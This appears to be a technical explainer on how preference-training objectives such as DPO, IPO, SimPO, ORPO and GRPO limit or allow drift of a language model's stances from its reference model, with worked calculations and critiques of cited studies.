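Even the exact optimum of the penalized objective can favour the rejected response if the reference model prefers that response strongly enough. With beta at 0.1 and a reference margin of −20, the rewards would have to differ by more than 2 for the optimum to rank the chosen response first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means more than 88% of people would have to prefer the chosen response. If only 75% did, the optimal margin would be about −9, and the optimum would still rank the rejected response first.

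According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and the penalized objective then have different goals, because the DPO loss keeps pushing the policy's margin upward while the penalized optimum stays below zero. Their own appendix acknowledges that the substitution at the heart of DPO's derivation works whatever the sign of the margin. The equivalence also survives if the labels reflect real proportions of people. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the chosen response and the dataset includes the dissenting labels too. The average loss is then lowest where sigma(beta × [policy margin − reference margin]) equals p, which puts the policy's margin at

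reference margin + ln [ p / (1 − p) ] / beta

Chen and colleagues derive the same formula for the optimum of DPO and of the penalized objective, and it holds for any reference margin, however negative. DPO widens the model's margin without limit only when all the labels on a pair agree, and then it does so even on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. The condition is therefore better understood as a test of whether the penalized optimum ranks the chosen response first than of whether DPO has the same optimum.

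Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. This figure depends on the size of the reward differences. The reward difference divided by beta averaged 0.20 nats, so the average difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.02 means people would prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. If 75% of people preferred it, the reward would shift the optimum by 11 nats instead of 0.20, but about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition, assuming normally distributed margins. The margins vary so widely that a large minority of pairs would violate it under most plausible assumptions.

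They also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They used the result as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs. As that portion grew, the share of violating pairs rose from 52.9% to 56.8% and then 60.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges answers against a baseline's, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, which adds an extra margin to the DPO loss, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

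Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger corruption leads to worse performance, but DPO did slightly better at 40% corruption than at 30%. A more corrupted reference also comes with worse starting weights and fewer clean pairs to learn from, so the results cannot show how much of the damage the reference term caused. The researchers also don't give a score for DPO with an uncorrupted reference under the same judge.

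They tracked the share of pairs for which the policy had improved on the reference but still favoured the rejected response. This share began at zero and rose under both methods. It then fell quickly under their method, while under DPO many pairs stayed just short of the correct order, as one would expect if the weight fades too early.

### Stances need much smaller margins

None of these experiments measured stances, and a model's stance can shift without changing which response it ranks higher in any pair. Each ranking compares only two texts, whereas the frequency of a stance depends on the total probability of all the responses that take it. As in the PPO example, raising a stance from 10% of answers to 50% takes only 2.2 nats of log-odds.

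Suppose the chosen response in a pair opposes a proposal and the rejected one supports it, and training makes every opposing response more likely relative to every supporting one by the same factor. Moving the model from 10% opposition to 50% raises the pair's margin by 2.2 nats. At a beta of 0.1, this lowers the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.45 and its loss from 0.69 to 0.59. Moving from 10% to 90% raises the margin by 4.4 nats and still leaves the weight at 0.39. If the reference margin was −20 nats, the supporting response remains more likely than the opposing one by over 15 nats, even though the model now opposes the proposal nine times out of ten.

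DPO can leave most rankings unchanged and still reverse a model's position if what the model learns from the pairs spreads to other responses. How far it spreads has to be measured. If the model learns only to reproduce the wording of the chosen response, the margin could rise by 20 nats with little effect on the model's position.

### Labels that all point one way

The formula for the optimal margin also implies that DPO's tie to its reference weakens as more raters agree. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal margin is 11 nats from the reference margin when 75% of raters agree and 46 nats from it when 99% agree. If everyone agrees, the optimal margin is infinite for any beta, so raising beta can't keep the policy near its reference.

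PPO's optimum doesn't have this problem as long as the rewards are finite. With DPO, the implicit reward can grow without limit, and the usual data make this more likely. Chen and colleagues note that the great majority of preference datasets have a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority's verdict. The loss therefore can't account for disagreement, even on questions that divide people evenly. An experimenter who labels the supporting response as chosen in every pair about immigration creates a deterministic preference by design.

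Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) partly in response. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives its loss as

( beta × [ policy margin − reference margin ] − 1/2 )²

The IPO loss is lowest when the policy's margin exceeds the reference margin by 1/(2 × beta), or 5 nats at a beta of 0.1, and it rises again if the margin grows further. A pair whose margin starts at −20 nats would therefore end at −15. The survey reports that Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on an artificial problem that involved choosing among options, with no text, and found that DPO could overfit while IPO avoided it.

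In real DPO runs, the shrinking weight slows the model's drift from its reference. After a gain of 46 nats at a beta of 0.1, the weight is only 0.01. But nothing stops the drift, so the final distance depends on when the developer ends the run.

### Responses outside the pairs

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so every other response can gain or lose probability without changing the loss if that ratio stays the same. Suppose a question about immigration has three possible responses. The reference model gives the supporting response 45%, the opposing response 45% and a refusal 10%, and the dataset contains a pair with the supporting response chosen and the opposing one rejected. The table shows two policies with the same DPO loss.

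| | Support | Oppose | Refuse | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Policy A | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.33 nats |
| Policy B | 9% | 1% | 90% | 1.79 nats |

Both policies favour the supporting response nine to one, so their DPO loss is identical. But Policy B's KL divergence from the reference is more than five times Policy A's, and it refuses to answer nine times out of ten, although the dataset contains no refusals. PPO would sample those refusals during training and penalise the policy for each one.

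Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in *The Importance of Online Data* with a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a policy might produce. DPO is guaranteed to reach the penalized optimum only if no possible policy gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. Without full coverage, DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference. In practice the divergence would be large but finite, because a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

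Song and colleagues also tested a remedy they call HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. (Yuan and colleagues later gave the same name to an unrelated method.) In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, HyPO beat DPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and stayed closer to the reference. The lower KL is direct evidence that the reference term in DPO's loss allows drift that an explicit penalty removes.

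Training can make the chosen response less likely as well as the rejected one, as in Policy B. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO can reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. If both responses lose probability, responses outside the pair must gain it, and Cho and colleagues observed such a shift in their experiments.

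Song and colleagues argue that if both responses in a pair are mediocre, a model that generalizes well should lower the probability of both and raise that of a better response missing from the dataset. But the loss doesn't ensure that probability moves to a better response. *Unintentional Unalignment (2024)* reports that it can even move from chosen responses to responses with the opposite meaning, an effect the paper calls likelihood displacement. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could therefore make it refuse less. The danger is greatest when the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses are similar, because lowering the probability of one then tends to lower that of the other. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the loss of refusals.

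The experiments tested safety, not political opinion, but the same thing could happen to a model's political stance. For example, a preference pair might contain two very similar responses that both support immigration and differ only in phrasing. If training on that pair lowered the probability of both, answers that oppose immigration could become more likely, even though no label favoured them.

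### Beta in theory and in a finite run

Beta sets how far the optimal policy is from the reference and scales the gradient that moves the policy toward that optimum. Descriptions of DPO usually mention only the first role. For example, *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes beta as controlling the strength of reference regularization and cites methods that adjust it for each batch or pair.

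The table gives both roles for three values. A pair's gain is the policy margin minus the reference margin.

| Beta | Optimal gain if 75% of raters agree | Gain at which the weight reaches 0.12 | Beta × weight at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 200 nats | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 20 nats | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 2 nats | 0.5 |

The two middle columns show the familiar role of beta, where a larger value puts the optimum closer to the reference and makes the weight fade sooner. Yang and colleagues show that as beta grows without limit, the loss divided by beta approaches zero for any pair whose policy margin has passed the reference margin, so any improvement on the reference, however small, ends training on that pair.

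The last column works in the opposite direction. A larger beta scales up the first gradient, so in a short run it can move the policy further from its reference. For example, suppose plain gradient descent acts directly on the policy's margin for a single pair whose label never varies, with a learning rate of 1. After 100 steps, the margin has gained about 4.4 nats at a beta of 0.1 but only 0.5 nats at a beta of 0.01. After a million steps, the smaller beta has produced the larger gain, about 457 nats compared with 92.

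The optimizer can hide this effect. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which Yuan and colleagues used. These optimizers divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by ten changes the updates very little. A smaller beta therefore doesn't shrink the early updates much, and mainly keeps the weight near one half for longer. Clipping large gradients can similarly reduce differences in update size.

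We can't tell from beta alone how firmly a DPO run held the policy to its reference. In a short run at a low learning rate, few pairs gain enough margin over the reference for their weights to fade, whether beta is 0.01 or 0.1, and models trained with the two values could end with nearly the same stances. Longer runs on the same data could leave their stances far apart.

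## What limits change in SimPO, which has no reference model?

Nothing in SimPO's loss refers to the model's starting point. Its updates shrink as training separates the two responses in each pair, but too slowly to preserve a stance the model already holds. SimPO models stay near the SFT model mainly because they start there and then train briefly, at a low learning rate, on varied data.

### From a log-ratio to an average

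DPO scores a response by comparing its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, but a deployed model writes text without any such comparison. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. In almost half of them, the trained policy still gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token. They therefore made this average the reward:

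reward(y) = beta × ln policy(y) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Beta only sets the scale. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5, far above the usual DPO values, because an average over tokens is much smaller than a sum.

Suppose a supporting answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −100, and an opposing answer of 150 tokens has one of −135. The supporting answer is more likely as a whole, by 35 nats, but the opposing answer has the higher average log-probability per token, at −0.9 against −1.0. SimPO's reward is this average multiplied by beta, so at a beta of 2.0 the opposing answer's reward is −1.8 and the supporting answer's is −2.0.

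SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token. Without this averaging, training has to inflate the probability of long text whenever the chosen response is the longer one. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from their Mistral 7B run, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive answers.

The last ingredient is the target margin, gamma, which SimPO subtracts from the chosen response's lead:

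loss = −ln sigma( beta × [ average log-probability of chosen − average log-probability of rejected ] − gamma )

The per-token margin is the difference in brackets. A pair meets its target when this margin equals gamma / beta. With beta at 2.0 and gamma at 0.5, the target is 0.25 nats per token, so a typical token in the chosen response is about 28% more probable than a typical token in the rejected one.

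### The loss does not stop at the target

The gradient for one pair is

−beta × sigma( gamma − beta × per-token margin ) × gradient of the per-token margin

As in DPO, the sigma factor is the pair's weight. The table shows how this weight changes at the settings above and at those Meng and colleagues later used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (beta = 10, gamma = 3).

| Per-token margin | Loss (beta 2.0, gamma 0.5) | Weight (beta 2.0, gamma 0.5) | Weight (beta 10, gamma 3) |
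|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

When the two responses are equally likely per token, the weight at the lower beta is 0.62. It falls to 0.50, the weight DPO gives every pair at its first step, when the margin reaches its target of 0.25 nats per token. It falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 1.25 nats per token, five times the target. As with DPO, the margin can grow indefinitely if every label on a pair agrees.

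Bhatia and colleagues measured only modest stance drift under SimPO, which they attribute to the target margin. They argue that the training signal "rapidly diminishes" once a pair meets the target, so the policy largely stops changing. SimPO's gradient doesn't support this explanation at typical settings.

The target margin looks even less likely to explain a small drift when we convert it to whole responses. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a target of 0.25 nats per token is a lead of 50 nats. Moving a model from 10% opposition to 90% takes 4.4 nats of log-odds, if training makes every opposing answer more likely by the same factor. That is 0.022 nats per token, which lowers the gradient weight only from 0.62 to 0.61, so a model could reverse its position with the weight almost unchanged. The target margin could still explain a small drift if most pairs were far beyond the target before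 training began.

### A uniform reference, with exceptions

Dropping the reference model from the DPO loss is equivalent to using a uniform one only when the two responses have the same length, though it is often described that way without this condition. Suppose the reference model gave every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 the same probability, so that each token had a log-probability of −11.5. For two responses of equal length, the reference margin would be zero. But if the chosen response were 20 tokens longer, the reference margin would be −230 nats, and the DPO loss for that pair would usually be near zero from the first step.

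Averaging over tokens removes this problem, because the uniform reference's average log-probability is −11.5 for a response of any length. DPO with per-token averages and a uniform reference is therefore exactly SimPO with gamma at zero. Length normalization can also be used with a frozen reference model, and the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this by averaging the log-ratio over tokens.

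The target margin, gamma, is harder to explain this way. *AlphaDPO* (2024) contains a theorem that SimPO is a special case of DPO with a uniform reference, but the proof gets gamma by using uniform distributions over different sets of tokens for the chosen and rejected responses. With a beta of 2.0 and a gamma of 0.5, each token of the chosen response would have to be 28% more probable under the reference than each token of the rejected one. A single uniform distribution gives every token the same probability, so the proof has to pick the token set according to which response was labeled as chosen.

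Length normalization also breaks the link to PPO's objective. With a uniform reference, the DPO derivation gives a reward of beta × ln policy(y) plus beta × ln Z, apart from constants. The second term cancels when two responses are compared. SimPO replaces beta with beta/|y|, so the second term becomes beta × ln Z / |y|, which cancels only if the responses have the same length. The length-adjusted probabilities, policy(y)^(1/|y|), also don't sum to one, so *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a separate normalizing sum for them.

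Reading SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference model is only an approximation, but it helps explain how SimPO can shift values. Suppose raters split evenly between a response that supports a position and one that opposes it, both labels are in the dataset, and the SFT model favours the supporting response by 0.3 nats per token. Under DPO, the gradients from the two labels cancel at the first step, and the optimal policy keeps the SFT model's margin. Under SimPO, again with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.75 when the opposing response is chosen and 0.48 when the supporting response is chosen. The net update therefore favours the opposing response until both are equally likely per token.

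A short training run won't get close to this optimum. Almost every sequence that a uniform distribution produces is gibberish, and the SimPO loss covers only two responses per prompt, so the loss alone could not teach a model to write. SimPO models write fluently because they start from the SFT model's weights, which also contain that model's stances.

### What keeps a SimPO model near its start

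Meng and colleagues give three reasons why SimPO models don't drift far: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers many domains and tasks, and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without losing earlier knowledge. A developer chooses only the first two, and both are easy to change.

The SimPO runs used learning rates from 3 × 10^−7 to 1 × 10^−6, which were 20 to 67 times lower than the rate used for SFT. Each run made one pass over the data in batches of 128. A dataset of 60,000 pairs, roughly the size of UltraFeedback, would therefore take about 470 updates.

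For the models that were already instruction-tuned, the training data also limited change. Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, then used a separate reward model to pick the best and worst as the preference pair. Because the starting model had written every chosen response, the limit is much the same as in on-policy training.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, provide the clearest evidence on the learning rate. They used SimPO to train the small open model Pythia 1B on a dataset of Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 1 × 10^−6, which works for DPO on this task, every SimPO run over-optimized, whatever its target margin, and the log-probabilities of the training responses fell to extremes. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10^−7. They conclude that the learning rate "can act as an anchor". But Meng and colleagues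 used the higher rate successfully on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the safe rate depends on the model and the data. Çağatan and Akgün also ran each configuration only once.

Direct measurements of distance are scarcer. Meng and colleagues compared the KL divergence of DPO and SimPO models from the reference at several values of beta and described SimPO's as "reasonably small". Raising beta reduced the divergence for both methods, though more sharply for DPO. SimPO's beta has no connection to a reference, but a larger value makes the weight fade over a much narrower range of margins (see the table's last column), which could explain why SimPO's divergence also fell.

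The SimPO paper measured this divergence on held-out chosen responses, not on text the trained models wrote, so the measurement could understate drift toward other kinds of answer, such as refusals. It also warns that, without explicit regularization, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, although it reports no collapse in well-tuned runs.

Benchmark scores offer an indirect check, and they suggest that losing the reference costs something, but not consistently. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, none of the four SimPO models in Meng and colleagues' main comparison fell more than 1.5 points below its starting model. Losses were larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

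| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

SimPO did clearly worse than DPO on two of the models and about the same on the others. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO lost nearly 19 points despite its reference term. More recently, *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho and colleagues) also found SimPO scoring lower than DPO on GSM8K, with 36.6 against 41.8 on Mistral 7B and 53.0 against 55.5 on Llama 3 8B. The paper describes SimPO as having no anchor, which is true of its loss. Gaps of a few points on mathematics don't show how far SimPO moves a model's opinions.

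### Maximum entropy, offline and online

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible responses. With N possible responses, a policy's KL divergence from the uniform distribution is ln N minus its entropy. Penalizing KL divergence from a uniform reference is therefore the same as rewarding entropy.

Çağatan and Akgün use this connection to give SimPO a theoretical basis. They start from the objective

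average reward + alpha × entropy

whose optimum gives each response a probability proportional to e^(r/alpha). Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, as in the DPO derivation, gives the loss

−ln sigma( alpha × policy margin )

The loss the researchers derive isn't yet SimPO. They acknowledge that they add length normalization and the target margin afterwards, for practical reasons, and that neither follows from the derivation. The derived loss therefore lacks length normalization, whose removal nearly halved SimPO's win rate in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

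They then tested whether the entropy objective works online, with the policy learning from its own responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no value model. One set of runs subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward, and the other added an entropy bonus of −(beta/|y|) × ln policy(y), with beta between 0.01 and 0.5.

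Runs with a KL penalty were stable at a learning rate of 1 × 10^−6, but with the entropy bonus, all three model sizes over-optimized at that rate. Lowering the rate to 1 × 10^−7 stabilized the smallest and largest models, though the smallest did just as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized even at 5 × 10^−8 and never outperformed its SFT model.

With a KL penalty, divergence from the reference model rose at first and then grew slowly. With the entropy bonus, it grew roughly linearly in the 1B and 6.9B models without immediate collapse, while similar divergence in the 2.8B model came with severe over-optimization. The steps between successive policies also kept getting larger, and tightening PPO's clip to 0.0001 in the 2.8B model didn't stop this.

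Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the direction in which each term pushes the policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows as the policy makes its own responses less likely, so it can reward further drift. When they reversed the bonus's sign to penalize entropy, the 1B model trained stably at the higher learning rate with some coefficients, but the 2.8B model still did not improve reliably.

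The comparison doesn't match the two terms in strength. The KL penalty applied a coefficient of 0.05 to the whole response's log-ratio, whereas the entropy bonus was divided by length. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum allowed, even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, gives the response's log-probability a weight of only 0.5/53, or about 0.009. The entropy runs may have failed partly because they had so little regularization of any kind. Each setting was also run only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model could be due to chance.

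Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the target margin, gamma, partly replace the reference model. They plot the reference margin during a DPO run and find that it stays within a narrow range, much like a constant gamma. But they plot batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs. The average over a batch of 64 independent pairs varies only an eighth as much as the individual margins, so a spread of 47 nats between pairs, like that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's reference margins, would shrink to about 6. A constant gamma can approximate the average reference margin, but it doesn't show which response the SFT model favoured in each pair.

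The fixed dataset is the more convincing part of the explanation. An online policy can generate new responses that exploit the reward model and be rewarded for them repeatedly. SimPO never samples from the policy, so it cannot reinforce such responses.

### ORPO and the pull toward chosen responses

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also works without a reference model, but adds a supervised term. Let p(y) be e raised to the average log-probability per token, so that an average of −1 gives a p of 0.37. The loss, as Meng and colleagues write it, is

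−ln p(chosen) − lambda × ln sigma( ln [ p(chosen) / (1 − p(chosen)) ] − ln [ p(rejected) / (1 − p(rejected)) ] )

The second part of ORPO's loss compares the odds of the two responses, and lambda sets its weight. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves a link between this part and SimPO's per-token margin for pairs in which the chosen response is already ahead. Raheja and Pochhi classify ORPO as a single-stage method because it can combine SFT and preference training. When it does, there is no separate SFT model for the policy to stay near.

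The first part of ORPO's loss is ordinary supervised training on the chosen response. It keeps making that response more likely even after it becomes more likely than the rejected one, and it prevents the loss from falling simply because both responses become less likely. This seems to help preserve skills. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 64.6 on GSM8K after ORPO training, about 14 points higher than after SimPO. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised loss to a later SimPO run on the same model, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1.

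The supervised term's effect on stances depends on where the chosen responses came from. If they are samples from the SFT model with its usual mix of opinions, imitating them keeps the policy close to where it began. If they come from another model and all oppose immigration, the term trains the policy to oppose it too, no matter how often the SFT model supported it.

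## What anchors a model trained with GRPO, with or without a KL penalty?

GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Its KL penalty is optional, and at common settings it is too weak to preserve a stance if the reward consistently favours another. Even without a penalty, GRPO models keep their old skills fairly well because they learn from their own responses. Learning this way protects a stance much less when the reward favours a different one.

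### One group of answers

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped updates but has no value model. Instead, it samples a group of G responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the response gets this same advantage.

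The SFT model from the PPO example opposes a proposal in 10% of its answers and supports it in 90%, so a typical group of ten contains one opposing answer and nine supporting ones. If the opposing answer earns a reward of 0.11 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.011 and the standard deviation is 0.033. The opposing answer's advantage is (0.11 − 0.011)/0.033, or 3, and each supporting answer's is −0.33.

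If the opposing answer had earned only 0.0011, the mean and standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, and the advantages would still be 3 and −0.33. Standardising removes the reward's scale, so GRPO pushes just as hard toward a stance that the reward model scores slightly higher as toward one it scores much higher.

The optional penalty subtracts beta × D from the objective for each response, where

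D = reference(y)/policy(y) − ln [ reference(y)/policy(y) ] − 1

D is zero if the two models give the response the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has brought the policy to an even split, D is 0.81 for an opposing answer and 0.21 for a supporting one. Their average is 0.51 nats, the same KL divergence as in the PPO example.

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the loss. GRPO therefore standardises the reward but not the penalty, so the same beta can have very different effects in the two algorithms.

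### An optimum that follows the reward's ranking

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this training comes to rest. They ignore clipping and treat each response as a single choice. At the resting point, every response that the policy still gives satisfies

optimum(y) = reference(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/beta )

where A(y) is the response's average advantage in groups sampled from the optimal policy itself. The multiplier in PPO's optimum is an exponential of the reward, whereas here it depends on how the response compares with the policy's other responses.

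For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun show that standardising the rewards is equivalent to leaving them unchanged and multiplying beta by their standard deviation. In the example above, a beta of 0.05 therefore acts like 0.05 × 0.033, or about 0.0017. The penalty weakens further as the policy converges on one stance, because the rewards then vary less.

The table shows how often the optimal policy opposes the proposal if the reference model opposes it 10% of the time and opposing answers always get a higher reward. The PPO column assumes a reward lead of 0.11, while the GRPO columns hold for a lead of any size.

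| Beta | PPO | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 91.1% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 58.5% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 11% | 31.6% | 59.2% |

With very large groups, GRPO would need a beta of 1.25 to stop at an even split, 25 times what PPO needs. Vojnovic and Yun note that TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, set beta to 0.04 by default in early 2025, and suggest that at such values the reward may mostly determine the optimum.

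The reference model's odds matter much less under GRPO than under PPO, where a rarer stance needs a larger reward lead. With very large groups, GRPO gives the better-rewarded of two stances at least 1/(1 + beta²) of the answers, or 99.75% at a beta of 0.05. This holds however rare the stance was in the reference and however small its lead, provided the lead is perfectly consistent. The only exception is a stance with a reference probability of exactly zero, which stays at zero. If the two stances earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the split of the reference (SFT) model, as it does under PPO.

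Real rewards are less consistent, which makes GRPO less extreme. Suppose each score also contains random noise, unrelated to stance, with a standard deviation of 1. Beta's effective value then stays close to its nominal value, and a lead of 0.11 takes the optimal policy to 62% opposition instead of 99.8%. How far GRPO moves a stance depends on what else affects the rewards in the group. Early in training, answers may differ widely in quality, and stance would contribute little to their rewards. Once the model writes uniformly good answers, the same small lead could determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

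According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO would have the same optimum as PPO if developers subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation and reweighted the penalty so that its gradient matched that of the usual KL divergence. A variant called Dr. GRPO already leaves out the division.

### Whether the penalty can rescue a vanishing stance

If the responses come from the current policy, the average of D in GRPO's penalty equals KL(policy ‖ reference), the quantity that PPO penalizes. But the gradient GRPO uses is that of KL(reference ‖ policy), with the two distributions swapped, because GRPO differentiates D for a fixed set of responses and so ignores how the update changes the probability of sampling each one.

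The swap matters most for a stance that training has almost eliminated. For a reference that supports the proposal 90% of the time, the table shows how strongly each penalty pulls the policy back as the policy's support falls. The pull is measured as the change in the penalty per unit of log-odds, before multiplying by beta.

| Share of answers that support | Pull from KL(policy ‖ reference) | Pull from GRPO's penalty |
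|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the fading pull in the middle column, using models that can either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses a fixed number of points, and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability of answering, the pull of the usual KL penalty contains the factor p × (1 − p). This factor approaches zero as answers become rare, so the penalty then does almost nothing to bring them back.

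A fading pull does not by itself move the optimum, because the reward's gradient fades by the same factor under ordinary policy-gradient training. Che and colleagues show that a policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each prompt would still learn when to answer. The collapse they describe occurs only if the model can abstain, answering everything loses points on average, and many prompts share limited parameters, so that training on hard questions also changes how the model handles easy ones. Under these conditions, within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began to recover.

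This matters for contested questions because a refusal counts as a neutral stance. If a reward model harshly penalized poorly rated political answers and scored refusals at zero, a similar process could teach a model to avoid politics altogether, even on questions where its answers would have scored well. None of these experiments tested this on opinions.

Standardising can also distort such a scoring rule. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage is plus or minus √(G − 1), whatever the size of its score. In an example from Che and colleagues, a rule deducts 4.5 points for a wrong answer, which should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% sure. Once answers are rare, the penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a 1-point penalty, and the threshold falls to 50%.

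Che and colleagues point out that the KL divergence with its arguments swapped would keep pulling the model back toward the reference model, but say that preference training doesn't use it. According to Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, standard GRPO in effect does use it, so the pull fades with PPO's penalty but not with GRPO's.

In a finite run, though, GRPO's stronger pull may seldom take effect, because it comes almost entirely from responses that take the rare stance. If the policy supports the proposal once in a thousand answers, about one in 125 groups of eight will contain a supporting answer. That answer then produces a gradient hundreds of times larger than usual, but the limits developers often place on gradient size would remove most of it.

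### Training with a weak penalty or none

Researchers use a wide range of KL coefficients. *Retaining by Doing* set beta to 0.05, close to TRL's default. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) set it to 0.001, and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) used no penalty. Without the penalty, developers don't have to run the reference model during training.

For tasks with checkable answers, removing the KL penalty usually changes little. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 41.5% before training, 53.4% after training with the penalty and 54.0% after training without it. With a reward that favours concise answers closely tied to the question, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so these runs mainly compare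 a very weak penalty with none.

*Retaining by Doing* is a better test because it compares a beta of 0.05 with a beta of zero. It trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then measured how much their performance dropped on other tasks. The balance between gains on the trained task and drops on the others was similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

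The formula for the optimum helps explain why accuracy barely changes. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, GRPO's optimal policy at a beta of 0.05 is right at least 99.75% of the time on any question that the reference sometimes gets right. Removing the penalty can raise this ceiling by at most 0.25 percentage points. In practice, accuracy is limited by how much the model learns before the run ends.

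The penalty can still matter for stability. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained a two-layer transformer to reverse a sequence of seven tokens, rewarding it only when the whole sequence was right. By the end of training, GRPO got 14.5% of sequences wrong with a KL penalty and 66.6% wrong without one. With eight tokens, the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. This is a toy task, but it shows that removing the penalty can do harm when successes are rare, even though it has been removed without harm in mathematics.

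None of these studies measured opinions, and there is no reason to expect their rewards to favour a political position. Measuring opinions directly might therefore show little drift, whatever the KL penalty. To test the anchor, an experiment would need a reward that scores one stance higher than others.

### What on-policy sampling holds in place

Like PPO, GRPO can directly reinforce only the responses the model samples. Han and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts in each of 500 steps, or 512,000 responses in all. If 1% of the prompts had been about immigration, a stance the model takes in one of every thousand answers on that topic would have appeared about five times.

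*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit with a differential equation. The equation follows GRPO's average update without a KL penalty, with responses sorted into good and bad types. With an accurate reward, a good type stays at zero probability if it starts there, but any positive starting probability lets it eventually take over, more slowly if it starts out rare. Solving the equation shows that a type starting at 0.1% takes about 12 times as long to reach half of all answers as one starting at 10%, and a type starting at one in a million takes about 375 times as long. Small groups lengthen the wait further, because most of them contain no example of the rare type.

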